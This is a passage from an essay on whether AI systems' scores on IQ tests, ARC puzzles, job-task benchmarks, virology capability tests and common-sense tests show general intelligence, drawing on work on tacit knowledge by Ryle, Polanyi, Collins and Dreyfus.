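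The score of 150 therefore means that GPT-5.4 Pro solved about as many puzzles as a person with an IQ of 150 would. It would mean that the model has that person's general ability only if the test measured the same ability in the same way in people and machines, and the memory example is a good reason to think that such tests do not.

### One factor or many

Psychologists check invariance by giving several tests to many members of each group and comparing the loadings. One AI system gives only one set of scores, so the check requires many systems. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 language models on 12 tests. They found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and that a strong general factor accounted for the pattern, much as Spearman had found with schoolchildren. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this paper and another from 2024 found a close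 positive correlation between AI systems' abilities and the amount of computation used to train them.

That finding suggests that the general factor may largely reflect how much developers spent on their models, which differ enormously in size and training. In a school with pupils aged five to sixteen, reading, running speed and shoe size would all correlate strongly because older children are ahead on all three. A factor analysis would find a general factor, and it would mostly be age. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor was more like intelligence or achievement.

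The factor is still useful for predicting how one language model will compare with another, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that machines and people don't belong on the same scale. They describe AI as superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and say it may be both within a single area. They understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. However, they think any way of reducing this ability to one number would be arbitrary. If one weighting of the tasks gives a machine a score of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different score.

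They also object to using human beings as the standard. Apes presumably have some general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and humans would fail a test that required communicating by echolocation, as dolphins do. Human vision takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear that it belongs in the same category as solving verbal puzzles. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, made a related objection in a 2024 essay for *Science*, noting that many researchers who study biological minds doubt that intelligence is a single general quantity that a machine could have more of.

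An overall score can be informative even if its weights are arbitrary. Statisticians also have to choose weights for a consumer price index, which is informative because most prices rise together. Similarly, GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 in all ten abilities on the battery, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

The objection is much stronger when we compare a model with a person. GPT-5 scores 90% if we count only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but 35% if we count only the other six abilities. People could therefore agree on all its test results and still disagree about whether it was close to human level or nowhere near it.

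Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that excellent performance on an IQ test doesn't justify assuming that a machine has broad abilities, and that a ridiculous mistake doesn't show that it lacks them. People who collect examples of chatbots failing at simple tasks tend to neglect the second point. Such a failure may be no more important than a professor's inability to find her keys, unless the job in question involves that kind of task.

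### Efficiency at learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet tried to avoid the problem by changing what a test should measure. As Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, explains, Chollet rejects performance as the unit of measurement and defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill at new tasks. Suppose that two students get the same mark in an exam, one after a single lesson and the other after a year of private tuition. They have the same skill, but most people would call the first student brighter. In simplified form, Chollet's measure, which he published in 2019, is the average across many tasks of this ratio:

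$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

"Difficulty of generalising" means how different the test is from anything the learner has met before. Under this definition of intelligence, a developer can't make a system more intelligent just by giving it more practice on the test, because practice increases the bottom of the fraction as well as the top.

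Chollet designed a set of puzzles, ARC, to put this into practice. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles resemble those in a Mensa test but require almost no knowledge. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), people with no training could solve every ARC-AGI-2 task.

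OpenAI's o3 scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2, despite its high IQ score. The foundation also ran a contest for 1,455 teams, whose programs had to run cheaply on limited hardware. The winning entry scored 24% at $0.20 per task. Commercial models then improved quickly, from about 18% for GPT-5 Pro (Fourati) to 85.0% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 (The Aggregate Digest, *AI Benchmark Digest*, 2026). Fourati had argued that the coherence-based score of 24% was realistic because it was close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2. That agreement looks like a coincidence between two unrelated scales, since ARC-AGI-2 scores soon rose by more than 60 points.

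It is hard to tell how much of the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores is intelligence in Chollet's sense, because the top of his fraction is easy to measure but the bottom is not. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program by Case and Danger that has no neural network, the kind of adjustable mathematical structure on which language models run. The program searches for short rules that fit the examples, using built-in pattern-detectors. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the winning 2025 entry, it scored 31.53% on a contest leaderboard. The program was not trained on books, so it uses far less experience than GPT-5.5, but Case and Danger gave it knowledge about shapes. Chollet's definition needs some way to weigh experience against built-in knowledge, which the percentage of puzzles solved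 does not provide.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, comes closer to measuring learning directly. It consists of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and how the game responds, and then plan a way to win. Testers count the player's actions to compare how efficiently people and machines learn during the game. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that even the top models scored below 1% at launch, and that Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

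The improvement took less than six months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, and the difference lies in the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and sends back its moves. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives them as follows:

- 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats the models of all companies alike.
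- 99.9% with an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state from one request to the next, so that the model doesn't lose its train of thought between moves.

The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models because, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* points out, rival developers can't use the proprietary adapter. The higher score is more suitable for comparing Astra with people, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The 37-point gap between the scores measures how much a model loses when it has to reconstruct its thoughts after every move.

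ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and Live Science puts the average reduction at 51.7% per level. This is strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what they have seen and cannot learn an unfamiliar task quickly.

This result doesn't settle whether Astra is more intelligent than people by Chollet's definition. Human players draw on what they have learned in their lives, while Astra draws on its training, which is vastly larger and may have included practice on similar games. People and machines had played the games more than a million times, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and some of the games are public. ARC Prize cautioned that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and predictable. That is consistent with what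 Chollet said in March, since real progress towards AGI can still fall short of it.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. AGI Society noted that neither specified a definition or a test. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine the claim that AI was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under Chollet's definition and under psychometric definitions like that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 would make it harder to argue today that the claim fails under Chollet's definition.

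### Whether the scores predict paid work

In people, scores on mental tests predict job performance to some degree. Finding out whether the same is true of AI systems requires measuring how well they do jobs. Burnell and colleagues say that tests of mental faculties cannot replace trying a system on the work it will do, and they cite two papers that measure such work.

In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI built GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the American economy. The tasks include writing a legal brief and preparing a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals wrote them, and others from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of cases. By December 2025, OpenAI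 reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

Mazeika and colleagues got a very different result with the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including video animations, architectural drawings and computer games. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

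Both results are from autumn 2025, and newer models would probably do better on each test, but the contrast is still instructive. A GDPval task comes with a clear description and the necessary files, and most of the tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. In Sternberg's terms, somebody has already formulated the problem, as in an IQ test. The freelance projects were often longer, involved many kinds of file, and required the system to check that a video looked right or that a game was playable. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning on the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, which would have been a better warning of trouble with the freelance projects than any model's IQ score.

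The 2.5% result does not prove that the machines lacked intelligence in the ordinary sense. Mazeika and colleagues compared them with specialists, and an untrained person with an IQ of 116 could not produce most of those animations or architectural drawings either. A fairer comparison would be with an untrained person who had a few months to learn the trade.

By September 2026, Astra's results on practical tests were higher but still uneven. AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figures of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, compared with 97.6% on some of the hardest mathematics problems that researchers have written for machines. These tests differ in difficulty, so the percentages don't show that Astra is twice as good at mathematics as at automation. But a person who could solve nearly all of those mathematics problems would be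 one of the best mathematicians alive, and we wouldn't expect them to have much trouble with office software.

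## Tacit knowledge and whether machines can acquire it

One explanation for results as uneven as Astra's is that practical skill is a different kind of knowledge from the kind found in books. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew this distinction in a 1945 lecture and again in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He used "knowing that" for knowledge of facts, such as the rule that bishops move diagonally, and "knowing how" for skills, such as playing chess well.

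Ryle argued that knowing how to do something must be more than knowing facts and applying them. People can consult rules intelligently or stupidly, and someone who does it stupidly might pick a rule that has nothing to do with the situation. If acting intelligently always meant consulting a rule first, people would need a second rule to pick the first one well, then a third to pick the second, and so on, and they would never act. So at some point people must act skilfully without consulting a rule first.

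The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the related point that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge tacit. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that someone who can ride a bicycle may have no idea how they keep their balance, or a completely wrong idea. Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, gives the example of English speakers, who pronounce the "th" in "this" differently from the "th" in "thing", though few of them know they do.

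Polanyi did work out what the cyclist has to do. A cyclist who starts to tip over must steer towards the side they are falling to, along a curve whose radius $r$ depends on the speed $v$ and the angle of tilt $\alpha$:

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}$$

A cyclist moving at 5 metres per second and tilting 5 degrees needs to steer a curve with a radius of about 29 metres to stay upright. At half that speed, the radius is about 7 metres. Nobody can do this calculation in the time it takes to fall off, and people ride well without ever having seen the formula. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don’t Know Know-How* describes a similar case. Friends of Destin Sandlin, an expert cyclist, built him a bicycle whose front wheel turns the opposite way from the handlebars. He couldn't ride it, even though he could say exactly what was different about it.

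### Three reasons why knowledge stays unspoken

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser, which other laboratories had built and published instructions for. Collins found that nobody succeeded using written sources alone. Everybody who got a copy to work had talked to someone with a working laser, and learning from a go-between who had never built one didn't help.

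Collins and Thorne (2026) explain one of the reasons in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. The laser needed a heavy capacitor (a device that stores electric charge) about the size of a car battery. Anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench. The wire from there to the top of the laser was too long for the rapid pulses of current, so the laser failed. Groups with working lasers mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame above the laser, which kept the wire short. Newcomers who copied this arrangement could succeed without knowing why it mattered.

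*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, an essay on Collins's work, objects that if nobody knew the length of the wire mattered, using a short one was a lucky result of copying, not knowledge. This is a fair point about the word "knowledge", but it makes the case more encouraging for machines, because a learner that copies successful practice closely enough can benefit from it even if neither the learner nor the teacher understands why it works.

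Collins later concluded that he had been mixing up several things. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is unspoken only because of circumstances. Perhaps the expert is keeping a secret, or doesn't realise that the learner needs to be told. It is out of a machine's reach only until somebody says it or records it.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks that people could in principle spell it out, and that a robot with fast enough reactions might even ride by Polanyi's formula. A machine without a suitable body can't perform the skill, but that is a problem of engineering.
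- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, like the sense of how to behave in traffic in a particular city. Collins thinks that nobody can spell this out "as far as we can foresee", so he regards it as the real barrier for machines.

Most skills involve all three. Collins notes that much of a master baker's work can be mechanised, but not the judgement of how much a loaf can vary and still be acceptable, because that depends on what people want from bread. A ward nurse may know which doctor never answers his pager, how to turn a patient without hurting him, and how bluntly to speak to a frightened family.

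Relational tacit knowledge can still cause long delays. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which indicates how slowly its vibrations die away. Western scientists did not manage to repeat these measurements until 1999, about 20 years after Russian scientists first made them. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not been passed on.

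### The argument that computers cannot be experts

Critics of AI have built an argument on these ideas:

1. Expertise rests on tacit knowledge.
2. Nobody can write tacit knowledge down as rules.
3. Computers run only on what somebody has written down.
4. Therefore, computers cannot be experts.

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known version of this argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). At the time, AI researchers were mostly trying to write intelligence down as explicit facts and rules. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described how people rely less on rules as they gain skill. A learner driver might change gear at a set speed because the instructor said so, whereas an experienced driver changes gear by feel and may drive worse when thinking about it. In the 1980s, engineers built "expert systems" by interviewing experts and turning their answers into if-then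 rules. The Dreyfus brothers argued that these systems could be competent at best, because experts asked for their rules can only give the ones they used as beginners.

Collins was not convinced by this comparison between experts and beginners. He accepted that skilled typists slow down when they think about the keys, but held that this is a fact about people. He argued that it doesn't show typing can't be done by rules, since a machine could follow them at any speed.

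The computer scientist Peter Denning revived the argument in a new book, *Turing's Mistake* (2026). His publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five areas of tacit knowledge that he thinks machine learning cannot capture: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. He calls the obstacle "the representation problem". A computer can work only on physically encoded data and instructions, and he says tacit knowledge resists encoding. For example, a virtuoso violinist can play beautifully but can't tell a pupil how.

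Denning's main evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a database of facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, which still did not make expert systems good enough to be experts. Cyc is strong evidence that people can't write down everything they know, but it provides little evidence about systems that learn without anybody writing the facts down.

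The argument also uses "written down" to mean both encoded as data and described in words. A recording of the violinist encodes her performance in great detail, although nobody has described how she plays. A computer needs its knowledge as numbers, but those numbers need not come from anyone's description. Denning expects neural networks to develop "machine tacit knowledge" that humans cannot understand. If that is possible, then knowledge doesn't have to be put into words before a computer can use it, and his remaining claim is that the machine's knowledge will be different from ours.

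One can even hold an extreme version of the second premise and reject the third. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that writing down tacit knowledge is impossible in principle, not just too much work. Its thesis is that language models are valuable because of abilities that nobody can spell out as rules.

### Learning without stated rules

DeepMind's program AlphaZero shows that a machine can acquire a skill that nobody has explained to it. David Silver and colleagues, who described it in *Science* in 2018, gave it the rules of chess but no human games and no advice. It began by playing random moves against itself. For any position, its neural network estimates who will win and gives each legal move a probability of being the best. AlphaZero uses these estimates to decide which lines of play to explore, and the exploration usually finds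 better moves than the network's first guess. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce this error:

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and $v$ is the result that the network predicted. For each move $a$, $p_a$ is the probability that the network gave it, and $\pi_a$ is the share of the exploration that went into it. (The full formula has another term that stops the network's settings from growing too large.) Reducing the first part makes the network predict results more accurately, and reducing the second makes it propose, without exploring, the moves that it previously found only by exploring.

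After nine hours of training, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155 and losing 6. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine. Chess players call this intuition, and Dreyfus thought computers lacked it.

Polanyi's favourite example of tacit knowledge also suggests that machines can acquire it. He observed that we can recognise a face among a million without being able to say how we do it. Phones now recognise their owners' faces, though no engineer wrote down how to do it.

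The economist David Autor applied Polanyi's idea to jobs in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He argued that automation had replaced clerks but not cleaners or managers because programmers can't write instructions for a task that people understand only tacitly, a problem he called "Polanyi's paradox". He described two ways round it. Engineers can simplify the surroundings, as when a warehouse arranges its shelves to suit its robots, or they can use machine learning, in which a program infers what to do from many examples of people doing the task successfully. Autor doubted how far machine learning would go. To recognise a chair, for instance, it helps to know what sitting is for, and he expected a program that relied on statistics to be right on average but to miss some important cases.

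In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus had already accepted that neural networks could learn without rules, but he argued that they might learn the wrong pattern, because any set of examples fits many patterns. He thought a network would pick out the patterns that matter to us only if it shared our needs, emotions and kind of body. This is a much better objection than the claim that computers need rules. AlphaZero's success at chess doesn't refute it, because chess has exact rules and a clear winner and allows unlimited practice, while work on a hospital ward has none of these features. Language models are a more relevant test because they learn from what people wrote for other people, so their examples already reflect human concerns.

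Some philosophers would still deny that a network's skill amounts to tacit knowledge. Martin Davies set stricter conditions in 1990, including that a single inner state must cause all the behaviour that a rule covers. A pupil who adds "s" to nouns they have never seen meets this condition, while one who has memorised a list of plurals does not. Davies did not think that neural networks could qualify. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can. The dispute matters for explaining how a model works, and perhaps for predicting how it will handle unfamiliar cases, but an employer would not need to settle it before using a machine that could do the job.

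### Learning from records of experts at work

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer service agents who answered questions by text chat for a software company. The company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Developers had trained it on past conversations and information about which agents were the top performers. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

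With the assistant, agents solved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled hardly improved. Agents with two months of experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months of experience who worked without it.

This is what we would expect if the assistant had learned the best agents' habits and passed them on to the others, since the best agents would have had little to learn. Nobody had to interview the best agents about what they did. The economists also found that the less skilled agents began to write more like the best ones. But part of the gain may have come from the links to technical documents that the assistant also suggested.

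The result counts against Smith's argument that AI can't handle conversations because nobody can collect data that represent them properly. He says this is why callers who reach a chatbot immediately look for a way to speak to a human. But records of old conversations were evidently good enough to improve new ones. Smith could reply that human agents were still deciding what to send. The job was also unusually easy to learn from records, since almost everything between agent and customer was text. A nurse's best work, by contrast, may be recorded only as a line in the notes saying that the patient had a comfortable night.

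Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested more directly whether a model can find what experts leave out. They gave GPT-4o 320 conversations between mathematics tutors and young pupils. Each conversation ended with a pupil's mistake and came with two replies to it, one from a novice and one from an expert. The model had to write down the steps the experts seemed to follow. For comparison, Cho and colleagues used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had drawn up by interviewing expert tutors.

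People with no experience of teaching mathematics then read one of the guides, or none, and replied to new mistakes. The table shows how far their replies fell short of the experts' on a ten-point scale:

| Guidance | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Guide based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide, after seeing the conversations | −0.09 |

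Novices did best with the guide that GPT-4o wrote after it was given experts' conversations with pupils. Without those conversations, its guide was no better than the one based on interviews with the experts. The improvement over the interview-based guide is less impressive than it looks, because it came almost entirely from replies that were more caring but not more useful, and GPT-4o did most of the scoring. It may have given novices higher scores for following its own advice to praise the pupil's effort. The knowledge it found was also what Collins calls relational, because anyone who noticed it could have written it down.

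### Knowledge that a community holds

Collins replies to such studies that records omit what experts learn from each other in conversation. Collins and Thorne describe an experiment in which Collins sent physicists a physics professor's paper attacking the standard method of detecting gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time. One of the physicists called the paper professionally done. They still decided not to pursue it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the style seemed wrong, and it looked like another outdated attack on relativity.

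According to Collins and Thorne, physicists acquire this judgement mostly by talking within small, closed groups. Language models get only the writing that comes out of these conversations, so they should do well on settled questions and badly at the frontier, where little has been written. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) gives an example of how much a model's answers depend on the texts it is given. A model supplied with ten papers from viXra, a website popular with physicists outside the mainstream, gave fluent answers about gravitational waves that agreed with those papers. ChatGPT 5.1, without the papers, agreed with the experts. But a person who knew only those ten papers would probably have answered much as the first model did.

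Collins and Thorne go further and claim that language models have not become better at reasoning. They say that when a model solves a puzzle that earlier models couldn't, it is because people have since written about the puzzle online or developers have corrected the answer by hand. This probably explains some of the improvement, and it resembles the contamination that inflates IQ scores. But it can't explain AlphaZero, which learned without any human games or writing, and it is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's efficiency on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which come without instructions.

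Collins and Thorne's point about spoken conversation is stronger, but it concerns access to information rather than what machines can learn. Human apprentices learn a community's unspoken standards by taking part, not from an explicit list. A network that can learn from examples shouldn't need a list either, provided that it gets the examples. Collins and Thorne accept that models may soon learn from speech, and that one could conceivably sit in on physicists' discussions, as Collins did for 45 years. They think that it would still lack something, since even Collins couldn't make all the judgements that the physicists made, because he had no general training in physics.

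So the barrier may be serious but not permanent. Hospitals and laboratories have good reasons to keep their conversations private, and a model with access to all speech would need some way to tell experts from cranks. Collins and Thorne worry that without the boundaries scientists maintain, speech would fill models with material that nobody could check.

### Virology questions and laboratory work

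Two experiments in virology help distinguish knowing about a practical task from being able to do it. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published by Jasper Götting and colleagues in 2025, test takers identify what has gone wrong in an experiment and what to do about it by selecting all the correct statements from a list. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities, even with internet access, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the leading model outperformed 94% of the experts.

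This is good evidence that models have picked up a lot of practical knowledge that even specialists often lack. But as with Sternberg's tacit-knowledge tests, someone had to put each problem into words, sometimes with a picture, before anyone could answer it. The test doesn't show whether a model would notice the problem in a working laboratory. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for a newer model, Beam, describes the test as a measure of practical knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out a whole project. Beam answered only the text-only questions, and 172 of the 279 questions in the full set require images.

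Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in the laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best language models of mid-2025. The participants had eight weeks to complete a series of standard laboratory tasks without human guidance. The people who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

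Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, which falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with language models also tended to get further through each task. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

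Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group given the models to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't show that the models were useless. It does make a very large benefit unlikely, at least for beginners using those models.

The trial also does not show that the models lacked the relevant knowledge, because a model could help only if the beginner asked the right question, described the situation accurately, and recognised a bad answer. In the group with language models, 40% never uploaded an image. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in a study that involved no laboratory work. Beginners with language models were about four times as accurate on written and computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet, but the models often did even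 better on their own, so the beginners evidently did not benefit from all of the models' knowledge.

On one task, which required analysing genetic sequences and recommending materials, the models frequently got both wrong. The beginners' lack of manual skill can't explain these errors, because this kind of problem can be put entirely into text.

Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn from a mentor how to keep them uncontaminated and judge their health by eye. More than half of the beginners in the internet group managed it with no mentor and no AI, which is the most surprising result for the theory of tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any language model. So at least some of the knowledge that scientists pass on in person can also be learned from videos, even by people who can't put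 it into words afterwards. Within the internet group, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were also more likely to succeed, which fits the view that the abilities IQ tests measure help people learn practical skills.

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of beginners doing laboratory work with help from 2026 models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so repeating the earlier trial with them would be worthwhile. Adding a third group whose model could watch the work through a camera would make the trial more informative. If that group did much better, we would know that the earlier models had mainly lacked information about what was on the bench.

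## Common sense

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and situations that nearly every adult has. People pick up most of it in childhood and could state much of it if asked, whereas a nurse's ability to tell that a patient is deteriorating takes years to develop and is hard to put into words. Hardly anybody writes down common-sense facts, such as that a wet floor is slippery or that someone who has just left by the front door is no longer in the kitchen, because every reader already knows them.

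Common sense also differs from reasoning ability. A brilliant reasoner who didn't know that ice cream melts might put it away in a cupboard. IQ tests don't test knowledge of such facts, so we can't tell from GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 150 whether it knows them.

### Writing common sense down

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", made common sense a goal of the field in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). He wanted a program that people could improve by telling it facts. It would have common sense if it could work out for itself a wide range of immediate consequences of what people told it and what it already knew. In his main example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport, and his car is at home too. The program should conclude that he ought to walk to the car and drive to the airport.

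Ten years later, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described an obstacle called the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules:

- After someone paints an object a certain colour, it has that colour.
- After someone moves an object to a certain place, it is in that place.

Suppose somebody paints a red chair blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. The rules for painting and moving imply that the chair is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they leave open whether moving a chair changes its colour. A programmer can add a statement that moving things leaves their colour alone, and another that painting things leaves them where they are. But with $M$ actions and $N$ properties, the programmer will need nearly $M \times N$ statements about what actions don't change, which is almost 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000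 properties.

People seem to assume instead that things stay as they are unless there is some reason to think otherwise. Classical logic can't express this rule of thumb, because the rule has endless exceptions (the chair might land in a vat of paint) and new facts never cancel old conclusions in classical logic. Researchers later devised logics in which new facts can cancel conclusions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

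Philosophers took up the wider problem of how a machine could tell what is relevant. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard must update its record of where the cup is, and of where the spoon is if there was one in the cup, but not the date or the colour of the teapot. A robot that knew as much as a person could not check every fact after every movement, and which facts matter depends on whether it is making tea or cleaning the cupboard. Dreyfus argued that recognising the situation would itself require judging what is relevant, and so on without end. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, pointed out that people overlook consequences too, which suggests that a machine needn't solve the problem perfectly to match them.

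Lenat's Cyc project was the largest attempt to carry out McCarthy's plan, and the textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, recounts one of its failures. Cyc was processing a story about a man named Fred shaving in the morning. Its database included the rule that people have no electrical parts, but Fred was holding an electric razor, so it generated a query about whether he was still a person while shaving. Each such error is easy to fix, but Cyc's developers never fixed them all.

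The frame problem doesn't arise in its original form for a language model, because the model keeps no list of sentences that it must update. Training gives it some ability to pick out what is relevant to what. The remaining difficulty is finding out how reliable that ability is.

### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The test taker must say what is too large. The answer is the trophy, but if we change "large" to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who had published the first example in 1972.

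The pairs make cheating difficult. The tester picks one sentence of each pair at random, so a program that always chooses the nearer noun will be right half the time on average. Levesque also excluded sentences with giveaways, such as "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", where a program could get the answer just from how often "racecar" and "fast" occur together.

In the only Winograd Schema Challenge contest, held in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a preliminary set of similar questions. By late 2019, a language model called RoBERTa, with extra training on questions of this type, had scored 90.1% on the schemas themselves, compared with around 95% for people. It had not been given explicit rules about everyday objects such as luggage. A language model can choose which noun "it" refers to by putting each noun in place of "it" and computing which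 sentence is more probable.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) concluded that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, but did not measure common sense adequately. This was a considerable concession, because Ernest Davis had written most of the published schemas. Some questions contained giveaways. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, which suggests the roof because people seldom repair trees. Earlier researchers had found 37 sentences of this kind among 273. Others had blamed lenient scoring and contamination, and found that models did much worse once they corrected for these problems.

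The more serious mistake Davis and his colleagues made was to assume that because people use common sense to interpret the pronoun, a machine would have to do the same. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had warned Davis in a 2011 email that the test would attract "clever tricks" instead of progress on understanding. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) similarly concludes that programs could exploit weaknesses in the test without having human-level intelligence.

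One replacement, WinoGrande, has about 44,000 questions written by paid online contributors and filtered by software to remove giveaways. People scored 94% on it, while RoBERTa scored 79.1%, 11 points lower than it had on the original schemas. That drop suggests that giveaways had helped RoBERTa on the original schemas, although Kocijan and colleagues consider many WinoGrande questions flawed as well. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 87.5% on WinoGrande.

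Kocijan and colleagues doubted that any large set of small, similar questions could test common sense. They suggested longer tasks without a fixed answer, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. People now use chatbots for both every day, often successfully. This success is better evidence of common sense than a pronoun test, but it is much harder to turn into a score.

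### Questions designed to catch models out

SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations, and tricks of wording. In one published example, somebody drops ice cubes into a frying pan while an egg is cooking, and the test-taker has to say how many whole cubes are left at the end. The question includes enough numbers to look like an arithmetic problem, but the answer is none, because the cubes melt.

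OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview scored 41.7% on the SimpleBench test, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 76.4% by November 2025, according to the benchmark's site. In 2026, the site ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable first among models with 81.9%, compared with 83.7% for people without specialist knowledge. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* notes that the human figure comes from nine people, who answered only some of the questions. A gap of 1.8 points is therefore far too small to show that people are still ahead.

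People get about one question in six wrong, so the test, like Stanovich's puzzle about Jack, Anne and George, also measures how alert someone is to tricks. Even so, a model that only matched words should do badly on questions whose wording suggests the wrong answer, so Claude Fable's score is hard to explain unless the model can use everyday facts that the questions don't mention.

### Rare cases and driverless cars

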